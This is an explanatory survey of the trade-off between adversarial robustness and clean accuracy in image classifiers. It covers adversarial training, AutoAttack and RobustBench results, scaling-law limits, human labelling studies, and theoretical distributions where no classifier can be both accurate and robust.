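# The trade-off between adversarial robustness and clean accuracy: theory, evidence and transfer to unsupervised fine-tuning

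## Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and four meanings of "trade-off"

A classifier is a function that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. In most robustness research, the inputs are images and the labels name what the images show. Most image classifiers today are neural networks. A training algorithm adjusts the network's numerical parameters until it labels a set of example images correctly. After ordinary training, the network also labels most new images correctly. But someone who knows its parameters can usually make it mislabel an image by changing the image too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call these altered inputs adversarial examples.

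The standard defence is adversarial training, in which the algorithm alters the training images in this harmful way and fits the network to the altered versions. This helps, but the network usually makes more mistakes on unaltered images. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) tested a network on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network labelled 95.2% of unaltered test images correctly after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares robust models with ordinary ones of the same architecture, still found a substantial loss of accuracy. Researchers call this the trade-off between robustness and accuracy. They disagree about what causes it, partly because they use the word "trade-off" for several different claims.

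### Two risks

Let x be an input, a vector of d numbers (for an image, its pixel values), and y its correct label. Pairs (x, y) come from a distribution D, and training uses n of them. The sampling ratio κ = n/d counts examples per dimension. A loss ℓ(f(x), y) measures how bad the classifier's output f(x) is when the correct label is y. The simplest is the 0-1 loss, which equals 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one; training algorithms replace it with a smoother function such as cross-entropy. Two averages over D then matter:

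Clean risk: R(f) = E[ ℓ(f(x), y) ]

Robust risk: R_ε(f) = E[ max over ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε of ℓ(f(x + δ), y) ]

The perturbation δ is the change to the input, and the perturbation budget ε limits its size in the ℓp norm. Under the ℓ∞ norm, each pixel can change by up to ε independently of the others, while under the ℓ2 norm, ε limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. A common ℓ∞ budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or eight steps on a 0 to 255 brightness scale.

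With the 0-1 loss, R(f) is the clean error and R_ε(f) is the robust error. Clean accuracy is 1 − R(f), and robust accuracy is 1 − R_ε(f). The Bayes classifier is the classifier with the lowest possible clean error for D, and its definition does not involve perturbations.

The number q satisfies 1/p + 1/q = 1, and the ℓq norm is the dual of the ℓp norm. So ℓ∞ pairs with ℓ1, and ℓ2 pairs with itself. Notation varies between papers. Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, write p for the dimension and δ for the sampling ratio, while Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018), in *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization*, use p for a norm on the classifier's weights and fix the attack norm at ℓ∞.

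### Adversarial training, and why attacks flatter a model

Nobody can compute an average over the unknown D, so adversarial training minimises the robust risk on the n training examples. For a network f_θ with parameters θ it seeks

min over θ of (1/n) Σ_i max over ‖δ_i‖_p ≤ ε of ℓ(f_θ(x_i + δ_i), y_i).

The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is the training. The inner problem has no closed-form solution for a neural network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts at a random point within the budget around x. At each of a fixed number of steps, it computes how the loss changes with each pixel, moves every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss, and projects the result back to the nearest allowed point if it exceeds the budget. After each attack, the training algorithm updates θ to lower the loss on the perturbed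 images. On CIFAR-10, they trained with seven steps of size 2 and a budget of 8, both on the 0–255 scale.

Robust accuracy measured with a particular attack is an upper bound on the true figure, because a stronger attack might succeed on images where that one failed. In tests by Mądry and colleagues, the same CIFAR-10 network scored 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, which suggests that gradient-based attacks rarely miss a much more damaging perturbation. They acknowledged that isolated higher maxima could still exist.

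Prach and Lampert (*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, 2024) note that computing a network's robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard in general, meaning that no efficient method is known. They instead compute a lower bound, using networks whose output never changes by more than the input does. If such a network scores the correct class more than √2·ε above every other class, no ℓ2 perturbation of size at most ε can change the predicted label. The share of test inputs that pass this check is called the certified accuracy. The true robust accuracy lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under the strongest attack tried.

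### Robust error is clean error plus boundary error

Suppose some allowed perturbation makes f wrong on an input. Either f was already wrong with no perturbation at all (δ = 0 is always allowed), or f was right on the clean input and a perturbation flips it. The two cases exclude each other and leave nothing out, so their probabilities add:

robust error = clean error + boundary error.

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) introduced the term "boundary error" in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* and built a training loss called TRADES on this identity. Boundary error is the share of inputs that f labels correctly but that lie within ε of the decision boundary, the surface where f's label changes. For the CIFAR-10 network above, clean error is 12.7% and the twenty-step attack shows that robust error is at least 54.2%. Boundary error is therefore at least 41.5%,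 which is most of the robust error.

The identity alone does not imply a trade-off. If clean error falls while boundary error stays the same, robust error falls too. Clean and robust accuracy conflict only where moving the decision boundary away from correctly classified inputs causes other inputs to be misclassified. Zhang and colleagues give an example where this is unavoidable. The input x is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, which is divided into stripes of width ε (ten stripes when ε = 0.1), and the correct label alternates from stripe to stripe.

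| Classifier | Clean error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes classifier (follows the stripes) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Constant classifier (always "positive") | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The Bayes classifier makes no mistakes on clean inputs, but every input is within 0.1 of a stripe with the other label, so an attacker can change its prediction on any of them. The constant classifier ignores the input, so an attacker can't change its predictions. It is wrong half the time, with or without an attack, and no classifier has a lower robust error.

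There is usually a range of compromises between two such extremes. A pair of clean and robust risks is Pareto-optimal if no other attainable pair is at least as good on both and better on one, and the Pareto curve is the set of all such pairs. Javanmard and colleagues trace it for linear regression by minimising λ·(clean risk) + (robust risk) for different values of the weight λ. This recovers the curve because both risks are convex functions of the parameters in linear regression, but it is not guaranteed to do so for neural networks. They also distinguish the Pareto curve from the curve that a particular training method traces as its training budget varies, which can lie above the Pareto curve but never below it.

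### The worst case for a linear model

For linear classifiers the inner maximum does have a formula, and most of the exact theory depends on it. Let the labels be −1 and +1, and let the classifier predict the sign of ⟨w, x⟩ for a weight vector w. The margin y⟨w, x⟩ is positive exactly when the prediction is right. A perturbation changes it to

y⟨w, x + δ⟩ = y⟨w, x⟩ + y⟨w, δ⟩.

Hölder's inequality states that |⟨w, δ⟩| ≤ ‖w‖_q·‖δ‖_p, so an attacker can lower the margin by at most ε‖w‖_q. The attacker can also achieve that much. Against an ℓ∞ budget the perturbation δ_i = −ε·y·sign(w_i) moves every coordinate the full distance in the harmful direction and lowers the margin by ε times the sum of the |w_i|. With an ℓ2 budget, a step of length ε straight along −y·w does the same job. Hence

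min over ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε of y⟨w, x + δ⟩ = y⟨w, x⟩ − ε‖w‖_q.

If w = (3, 4), ε = 0.15 and an input has margin 1, the ℓ2 attacker reduces the margin by 0.15 × 5 = 0.75, and the prediction does not change. The ℓ∞ attacker reduces it by 0.15 × 7 = 1.05, which flips the prediction.

The difference grows with the dimension. If all d weights are equal and ‖w‖_2 = 1, then ‖w‖_1 = √d, which is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image of 3,072 pixel values. An ℓ∞ attacker can combine the effects of many small weights into a large change in the output, even though each weight has little effect alone.

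Under this formula, boundary error is the probability that the margin lies between 0 and ε‖w‖_q, so a linear model is robust when its margins are large relative to the dual norm of its weights. The formula also turns the min-max problem into an ordinary minimisation. For the ℓ∞ case, Yin and colleagues write that a loss φ that decreases with the margin is largest at the smallest margin, so the robust loss is φ(y⟨w, x⟩ − ε‖w‖_1). For regression with squared loss and an ℓ2 budget, Javanmard and colleagues derive the corresponding worst-case loss, which is proportional to (|y − ⟨w, x⟩| + ε‖w‖_2)².

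### Four claims under one name

*Robust Alignment* (2026) calls the trade-off an inherent flaw of adversarial training, but also cites theoretical work that casts doubt on whether robustness must reduce accuracy. Both can be right, because "trade-off" refers to at least four claims of differing strength.

The strongest meaning is that the conflict lies in the distribution D itself, so no function, including the Bayes classifier, is both robust and close to the best clean error. The striped interval has this property. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs another distribution that has it, and stresses that the conflict does not come from a shortage of samples. If real images were like this, neither more data nor larger networks would remove the trade-off. Finding that images of different classes often lie within 2ε of each other would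 support this view of real images, because no classifier can be right throughout both neighbourhoods when they overlap. A single classifier with high clean and high robust accuracy would refute it.

Many researchers think that classifier exists and is the human visual system. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) rejects the distributional explanation for this reason. Tsipras and colleagues counter that people score below networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks exploit brittle features to which people are insensitive. Human vision therefore shows that good robust accuracy is possible, but not that it is possible at a network's level of clean accuracy. Distances between images are more direct evidence. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) found that the closest two CIFAR-10 training images with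 different labels are 0.212 apart in ℓ∞, about seven times the usual budget of 0.031. This is strong evidence against the distributional explanation for CIFAR-10, although Yang and colleagues concede that a finite set of images cannot settle how close the classes come in the full distribution.

A more modest claim is that a robust and accurate classifier exists but lies outside the model class, the set of functions that a given kind of model can represent. Nakkiran proves that this can happen, using tasks where some linear classifier is accurate but none is robust, while a more complex classifier is both. If the model class is the limit, clean and robust accuracy should rise together as the network grows while the data stay the same. Mądry and colleagues saw an extreme case on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, where very small networks that learned well under ordinary training gave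 every image the same label under PGD training. The claim looks weak for large networks. Yin and colleagues report that a standard deep network can reach about 96% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images but only 47% on the test images. A class too limited to represent a robust classifier would be unlikely to fit the perturbed training set so well, though this fit does not prove that the class contains a function that is robust on new images.

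The word "fundamental" in a title or theorem can refer to either of these two claims. Javanmard and colleagues call their Pareto curve fundamental because it holds even with unlimited data and computation, but it covers only linear predictors. Bahmani (2024), in *A Fundamental Accuracy—Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification*, shows that predictors must lose accuracy to become robust whenever a chosen class contains no smooth, near-optimal predictor. This result is about the distribution if the class contains every function, but it may describe only the models if the class is narrower.

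The claim about data is that the class contains a good classifier, but n examples are too few to find it. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) point out in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* that this conflict, unlike those in the distribution or the model class, disappears with infinite data. One test is to increase n and measure the drop in clean accuracy, but the published results do not obviously agree. Raghunathan and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 that the drop shrinks as the training set grows. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improves clean accuracy when examples are few, most clearly on MNIST, and that the drop appears only as the training set grows. The two results are compatible if the drop first grows with n and later shrinks. The claim would be refuted if the drop levelled off above zero as n increased, but neither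 experiment reaches the large-n limit needed to settle this.

The weakest claim is that the training procedure causes the trade-off. The data and model class are sufficient, but the particular loss or optimiser produces a worse classifier than they allow. Supporting this claim requires raising both clean and robust accuracy by changing the procedure while keeping the data and architecture fixed. Yang and colleagues, who call the trade-off "a consequence of current robustness methods", improved both by adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, to existing robust methods. Methods that add unlabelled images do not isolate the procedure, because they also change the data. Evidence against the claim would be a proof that every learner fails with n examples, or a finding that many different procedures level off at about the same accuracy. Prach and Lampert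 point to evidence of the second kind, a large comparison in which architectures and training techniques with very different computing demands reached similar robust accuracy.

The boundaries between the claims are not sharp. Nakkiran treats computational difficulty as a separate hypothesis, in which a robust classifier may exist and the data may determine it, but no efficient algorithm can find it. This extends the claim that one training procedure fails to all practical procedures. He also observes that if gradient-based training only reaches simple networks, its failure could count as a limit of the algorithm or of the class of functions it effectively searches.

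## The accuracy cost measured on image benchmarks

Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy more as the perturbation budget grows. Tsipras and colleagues trained the same CIFAR-10 network at several ℓ∞ budgets. Clean accuracy was 92.20% after ordinary training and fell to 89.64% at a budget of 2/255, 86.54% at 4/255 and 79.57% at 8/255. Under attack at 8/255, the network trained at that budget had a robust accuracy of 41.93%, compared with 0% for the ordinary network. Leaving half the images in each training batch unaltered at 8/255 raised clean accuracy to 84.72% but lowered robust accuracy to 37.56%.

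The loss of clean accuracy also depends on the dataset. Mądry and colleagues' method lowered it by only 0.4 points on MNIST, from 99.2% with ordinary training to 98.8%, but by 7.9 points on CIFAR-10. The robust MNIST network still scored 89.3% under their strongest PGD attack.

*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) compares 18 classifiers with ordinary training on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Tsipras and colleagues cite the results as showing a similar trade-off across architectures. But the networks differ in many ways besides accuracy, so the comparison does not show that making any one of them robust would lower its clean accuracy.

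### AutoAttack, RobustBench and the re-tests

Early robust accuracies are hard to compare because each team chose its own attack. In 2020 Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with the same settings on every model and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists the four. Two use Auto-PGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. One of these raises the cross-entropy loss, while the other targets a particular wrong class with a loss based on differences between class scores. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that flips the label. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random square-shaped changes and needs only the model's outputs, so it can succeed where gradients are misleading.

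*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, is a public leaderboard of models tested with AutoAttack. It generally excludes defences that make random predictions, run an optimisation loop for each prediction or have gradients that are mostly zero, because these often make gradient-based attacks harder without making the model much more robust. The choice of attack also changes the result. In an example from the documentation, a model's robust accuracy on 50 CIFAR-10 images is 58% against plain PGD, 54% against the first Auto-PGD attack and 52% after the second.

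*RobustBench* reports that AutoAttack also lowered almost all the robust accuracies in a large set of earlier papers. *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (Bai, Luo and colleagues, 2021) lists a network by Carmon and colleagues at 63.10% under ten-step PGD, while RobustBench lists it at 59.53% under AutoAttack. A network by Ding and colleagues fell from 47.18% to 41.44%, even though the original test had used 100 steps of PGD. Extra steps do not help much if the attack follows an unhelpful loss. The network by Mądry and colleagues fell less, from the 45.8% they had measured to 44.04%.

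A few defences failed almost completely under strong attacks. *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks* (2020) has 93.79% clean accuracy on RobustBench but only 0.26% robust accuracy. A model like this can look like an exception to the trade-off if it is tested only against weak attacks, because its clean accuracy is close to that of an ordinary network.

AutoAttack can also miss perturbations, so the leaderboard has a second column for the lowest robust accuracy under any known attack. One network with a modified activation function, from *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (2020), scored 18.50% under AutoAttack but 7.40% under Square Attack with 30 restarts. The leaderboard figures below come from the second column.

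### More images raised both accuracies

Clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 have risen together since 2018. The top network on RobustBench in April 2026 came from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). It has 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy, compared with 87.14% and 44.04% for the network by Mądry and colleagues. *VanillaBench* noted in July 2026 that the leaderboard's newest model dated from 2024, so progress has either slowed or moved off the leaderboard.

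Most new entries changed the network, the training images and the procedure at once, which makes it hard to say what helped, but a few pairs are more informative. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal et al., 2020) trained a WideResNet-70-16 (70 layers deep and 16 times the basic width) with and without additional images. The additional images raised clean accuracy from 85.29% to 91.10% and robust accuracy from 57.14% to 65.87%. An ordinary network already scores about 95%, so it could gain at most about 5 points of clean accuracy from more images, less than the 5.8 points gained here. The gap between ordinary and robust training must therefore have narrowed, which is good evidence that a shortage of data caused part of the loss in clean accuracy.

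A larger network did much less on its own. With only CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, Gowal and colleagues got 85.64% clean and 56.82% robust accuracy from a WideResNet-34-20, almost the same as from the deeper WideResNet-70-16. With the additional images, the WideResNet-70-16 beat a WideResNet-28-10 by 1.6 points on clean images and 3.1 under attack, although these two networks also differ more in size. The model class does not seem to be the main limit on accuracy for networks this large, at least on the original training set.

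Later work used images generated by diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into any number of images resembling their training set. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi et al., 2021) reached 88.54% clean and 64.20% robust accuracy with a million generated images and a WideResNet-70-16. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) used 100 million images with the same architecture and reached 88.74% and 66.10%. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang et al., 2023) used 50 million images from a better diffusion model and raised both accuracies by about 4.5 points, to 93.25% and 70.69%. Other training details differ between these papers, but image quality seems to have mattered more than the hundredfold increase in the number of images.

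Generated images make the claim about data harder to interpret. A generator trained only on CIFAR-10's training images adds no new observations, yet its images still improve the classifier. Some of the information the classifier lacked must therefore have been in the original 50,000 images, but adversarial training on those images alone failed to extract it. The improvement is evidence of a weakness in the training procedure as well as a shortage of data.

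### The remaining gap to ordinary models

The leader's clean accuracy is 93.68%, which is 5.8 points below the 99.50% of the best ordinary CIFAR-10 model in *VanillaBench*. It is only 1.1 points below the 94.78% that RobustBench gives for an ordinary network, but that network is a WideResNet-28-10, which is much smaller than the leader.

On ImageNet the gap is wider. According to Croce and colleagues, the leader in May 2026 was a Swin-L transformer from *MIMIR* (2023), with 78.62% clean and 59.68% robust accuracy at a budget of 4/255. The best ordinary model reaches 91.00% clean accuracy. Another Swin-L, from *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023), was second with 78.92% and 59.56%. The order of the two means little, because the choice of test images can matter more than the difference between them. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned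 categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports 62.3% robust accuracy for the second network on a different sample of 1,000 ImageNet images.

| Date | Model | Benchmark and ℓ∞ budget | Attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Mądry and colleagues, original test | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 20-step PGD | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| 2017 | Mądry and colleagues, re-test | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AutoAttack | 87.14% | 44.04% |
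| 2020 | Gowal and colleagues, no additional images | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AutoAttack and MultiTargeted | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 2020 | Gowal and colleagues, additional images | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AutoAttack and MultiTargeted | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | Rebuffi and colleagues, 1 million generated images | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AutoAttack and MultiTargeted | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| 2023 | Wang and colleagues, 50 million generated images | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AutoAttack | 93.25% | 70.69% |
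| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues, 300 million generated images | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AutoAttack | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| 2020 | Best ordinary model | CIFAR-10 | none | 99.50% | not measured |
| 2023 | *MIMIR*, Swin-L | ImageNet, 4/255 | AutoAttack | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| 2022 | Best ordinary model | ImageNet | none | 91.00% | not measured |

MultiTargeted, in the table, is an attack that aims at several wrong classes in turn.

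Comparing a robust model with the best ordinary one exaggerates the accuracy lost to robustness, because the two also differ in architecture and often in training data. *VanillaBench* therefore also pairs robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a related architecture. This reduces the average accuracy gap from 12.0 to 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, from 17.9 to 8.5 on ImageNet, and from 29.5 to 17.5 on CIFAR-100. About half of the pairs across the whole benchmark use a related architecture, because nobody had published an ordinary result for the exact one. For the ten CIFAR-100 models with an exact match, the average gap is 14.0 points.

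Even these pairs differ in training data. Many of the robust CIFAR models were trained on millions of generated images that the ordinary models were not. With equal data, the ordinary models would probably be somewhat more accurate and the gap would be wider.

### Scaling laws and a limit near 90%

If more images and larger networks help, it is natural to ask how far they could go. Bartoldson and colleagues trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated CIFAR-10 images. They varied the quality of the images too, measuring it by FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images that is 0 for a perfect match. One of the formulas they fitted to the test loss was

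L = A/P^α + B/n^β + E,

where P is the number of parameters and n the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the training set grows. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited images. B and E depend on image quality.

For a fixed computing budget, it was best to increase the number of parameters P and the number of training images n at about the same rate. By this standard, Wang and colleagues had used too large a network and too few images. With the same training compute, a network with 79 million parameters reached 71.59% robust accuracy, against 70.69% for their 267-million-parameter network. Clean accuracy was almost the same, at 93.11% and 93.25% respectively.

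The remaining loss E was 0.56 for one of the best generators and would still be an estimated 0.48 with perfect images. A loss of 0.48 corresponds to a ceiling of about 90% robust accuracy. Getting close to that ceiling would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips available in 2024. The record network needed a little over 10^21, so the prediction extends far beyond the measurements.

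The ceiling remains even with unlimited data and parameters, so its cause could be the image distribution, the WideResNet design or the training method. Bartoldson and colleagues varied none of these, so their fit can't be used to separate the effects. They also fitted the formula to a training loss that combines clean and robust performance, so it does not give a separate limit for clean accuracy.

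### Attacked images that people get wrong

Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that the attacks were partly responsible for the ceiling on robust accuracy. AutoAttack had fooled their best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Three members of the team labelled these attacked images and then the originals. On average they did 25% worse on the attacked images, so small perturbations chosen to fool a robust network can also mislead people.

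Human accuracy on the whole test set comes to 90.46%, assuming that people would correctly label the 7,371 attacked images that the network got right. This is very close to the ceiling from the scaling law. It probably overstates human robust accuracy, because the attack targeted the network and nobody can run the same attack on a person.

They also asked GPT-4 to label the attacked images. They counted an image as valid if at least one person recognised its original class with high confidence, or if two of the four labellers, including GPT-4, chose that class. The other 727 images were invalid. On 39% of these, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

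The figure is imprecise because it relies on three raters from the team that built the network, and the close match with the scaling law may be partly luck. But the invalid images show that a classifier meant to agree with people should not aim for 100% robust accuracy at 8/255.

The human study's finding is compatible with the wide separation that Yang and colleagues measured between CIFAR-10 classes, because an attacked picture of a horse can look like a deer without lying close to any real photograph of a deer. A classifier could then still give every attacked image its original label, even where people would disagree. The human study is therefore better evidence about whether the benchmark's labels make sense after an attack than about whether robustness and clean accuracy conflict.

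Robust networks also do not divide images into classes as people do. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, on each of which two of four robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each classifier matched people's choices about half the time on the pictures designed to make it disagree with another. The average had to be 50%, because exactly one of the two disagreeing classifiers matches each choice. A better test used 17 other robust models that had played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

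So today's robust networks are not simply weaker versions of human vision. But these pictures are unusual by design, and the result does not show how often networks and people disagree on ordinary photographs.

### Higher clean accuracy at almost the same robustness

Some methods recover much of the lost clean accuracy without losing much robustness. *MixedNUTS* (2024) combines the outputs of an ordinary network and a robust one. On CIFAR-100, Croce and colleagues list it at 83.08% clean and 41.80% robust accuracy, compared with 75.22% and 42.66% for the most robust single network.

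If these robust accuracies are close to the true values, the data distribution cannot have forced the single network to lose those 7.9 points, because there is a function that recovers most of them. We cannot tell from this result which of the other explanations is right, because a pair of networks is a larger model class than one network, and its two members also had different architectures and training images.

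*Robust Alignment* isolates the effect of the training procedure more cleanly. Wang, Ye and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and identified the training images that it classified correctly but that an attack with a tenth of the usual perturbation budget could make it misclassify. Weakening the training perturbations on only these images barely changed robust accuracy and, with a suitable perturbation size, improved clean accuracy. Doing the same to the other images badly damaged robustness. Some of the clean accuracy lost in standard adversarial training was therefore avoidable without changing the data or architecture. The experiment can't show how much of the loss would remain under the best possible procedure.

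### When adversarial training raises clean accuracy

Adversarial training sometimes improves clean accuracy. With small training sets, Tsipras and colleagues found a clear benefit on MNIST and a weaker one on CIFAR-10 and on a version of ImageNet with its classes merged into a few broad groups. The benefit appeared under both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbation budgets.

On the full MNIST training set, their models' clean accuracy rose slightly, from 99.31% after ordinary training to 99.36% with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 and 99.41% with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. These gains amount to five and ten images in a test set of 10,000, too few to establish a real benefit, but they suggest that a modest budget barely reduces clean accuracy on MNIST. With a larger ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, clean accuracy fell to 97.37%.

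The improvement in clean accuracy from adversarial training on small datasets is evidence against any account in which robustness always reduces clean accuracy. It is still compatible with a data distribution in which the two goals conflict, because a learner with few examples may be so far from the best classifier that the restriction imposed by adversarial training makes it more accurate.

Training on adversarial images can also raise clean accuracy on a large dataset. *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2020) introduced AdvProp, which did so on ImageNet, with more than a million training images. AdvProp trains one network on both clean and adversarial images but gives each kind its own batch normalisation layers, which rescale the network's internal values using their mean and variance. At test time the network uses only the layers for clean images.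 The result shows that training on adversarial images need not lower clean accuracy if the network can process the two kinds separately. However, AdvProp aims to improve clean accuracy rather than resistance to attack, so it does not provide a network that escapes the trade-off.

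## Data on which no classifier can be both accurate and robust

Tsipras and colleagues constructed a distribution to force a choice between clean and robust accuracy. It has one strong feature that an attacker cannot reverse and many weak features that the attacker can reverse.

### One strong feature and many weak ones

The label y is −1 or +1 with equal probability. The first feature, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of the remaining k features is normal with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small. The features are independent given the label.

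Suppose p = 0.95 and there are 10,000 weak features with η = 0.03. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51% of the time, but averaging the features cancels most of the noise. The average has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. The sign of x₁ matches the label only 95% of the time, so a classifier trained for clean accuracy should rely on the weak features.

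An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 2η, or 0.06, can subtract 0.06y from every weak feature. This changes each feature's mean from 0.03y to −0.03y, so the average of the features has the wrong sign 99.9% of the time. The same budget is too small to change the sign of x₁, which is always −1 or +1, so a classifier that uses only x₁ is right 95% of the time with or without an attack.

### Why the conflict holds for every classifier

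Tsipras and colleagues prove that this dilemma has no clever way out. If a classifier has clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ, and the ℓ∞ budget is at least 2η, then

robust accuracy ≤ δ·p/(1 − p).

With p = 0.95 the limit is 19δ, so a classifier with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76% robust accuracy, and one with 99% clean accuracy at most 19%. The limit falls to zero as clean accuracy approaches 100%.

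The proof relies on one fact: after the attack, the weak features have exactly the distribution that they would have had under the other label. A classifier can't tell an attacked positive example from a clean negative one by looking at them. Two probabilities then describe everything that matters about the classifier:

- a is the probability that it predicts the opposite label when x₁ and the weak features' mean have the same sign.
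- b is the probability that its prediction matches x₁ when the two signs differ.

(Both are averages over the two possible signs of x₁.) On clean data, the weak features' mean always has the sign of y. With probability p, x₁ has it too, and the classifier errs with probability a. With probability 1 − p, x₁ is wrong, and the classifier errs if its prediction matches x₁. So

clean error = p·a + (1 − p)·b.

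Under the attack, the weak features' mean has the sign of −y. With probability p, x₁ still equals y, so the signs differ and the classifier is right with probability b. With probability 1 − p, both signs are wrong, and the classifier is right only if it predicts the opposite of both. So

accuracy under this attack = p·b + (1 − p)·a.

The term p·b is p/(1 − p) times the matching term in the clean error, (1 − p)·b. The term (1 − p)·a is at most p/(1 − p) times its matching term, p·a, because p is at least 1/2. Accuracy under the attack is therefore at most p/(1 − p) times the clean error. Robust accuracy can be no higher than accuracy under any one attack, so the same bound applies to it.

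The theorem applies to any classifier, however it was trained, including deep networks, linear models and the Bayes classifier. A second theorem in the same paper covers only linear support vector machines. For these, minimising the ordinary loss gives more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy, while minimising the adversarial loss gives p for both.

The limit is also tight at δ = 1 − p, where it equals p, because the classifier that uses only x₁ reaches it. So a robust classifier does exist for these data, but it loses the last five points of clean accuracy because x₁ is imperfect. If p were 1, x₁ alone would give perfect clean and robust accuracy, however many weak features there were.

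### Accuracy formulas for a Gaussian mixture

The same conflict appears when the strong feature is continuous. Let the two labels be equally likely and let x be normal with mean yμ and variance 1 in every direction. This is a balanced, isotropic Gaussian mixture. For a linear classifier with weights w, the margin y⟨w, x⟩ is then normal with mean ⟨w, μ⟩ and standard deviation ‖w‖₂. The strongest attack lowers every margin by ε‖w‖_q, so

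clean accuracy = Φ( ⟨w, μ⟩ / ‖w‖₂ )

robust accuracy = Φ( (⟨w, μ⟩ − ε‖w‖_q) / ‖w‖₂ ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t.

Let the mean be 2 on one feature and 0.1 on each of 400 others, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2. The Bayes classifier uses the mean as its weights, so ⟨w, μ⟩ = 4 + 400 × 0.01 = 8 and ‖w‖₂ = √8 ≈ 2.83, which gives a clean accuracy of Φ(2.83), or 99.8%. The ℓ1 norm of the weights is 2 + 40 = 42, so an attacker can lower the margin by 0.2 × 42 = 8.4. This is more than the average margin of 8, so robust accuracy is only Φ(−0.14), or 44.4%.

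Using the first feature alone gives Φ(2) = 97.7% clean and Φ(1.8) = 96.4% robust accuracy. Intermediate weights on the weak features give intermediate results:

| Weight on each weak feature (first feature has weight 1) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.7% | 96.4% |
| 0.01 | 99.1% | 91.5% |
| 0.02 | 99.5% | 82.3% |
| 0.05 (Bayes classifier) | 99.8% | 44.4% |

Gaining the last 0.3 points of clean accuracy lowers robust accuracy by 38 points. These figures are for fixed weights; classifiers fitted to a finite sample from such a mixture behave differently.

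*Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) derives the most robust linear classifier for any ℓ∞ budget ε. Its weights are the means after soft-thresholding, which moves each mean towards zero by ε, stopping at zero. In the example, a budget of 0.2 leaves a weight of 1.8 on the first feature and zero on the others.

### How large the budget has to be

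Soft-thresholding implies that accuracy and robustness can conflict even when the attack budget is smaller than the weak signal. At ε = 0.05, half the weak mean, the most robust classifier still uses the weak features but gives them less weight. The conflict is slight at this budget. The most robust classifier has 98.6% robust accuracy and 99.65% clean accuracy, compared with 98.2% and 99.77% for the Bayes classifier. At ε = 0.1, the weak features become useless under attack. The Bayes classifier then has 91.0% robust accuracy, while the first feature alone gives 97.1%.

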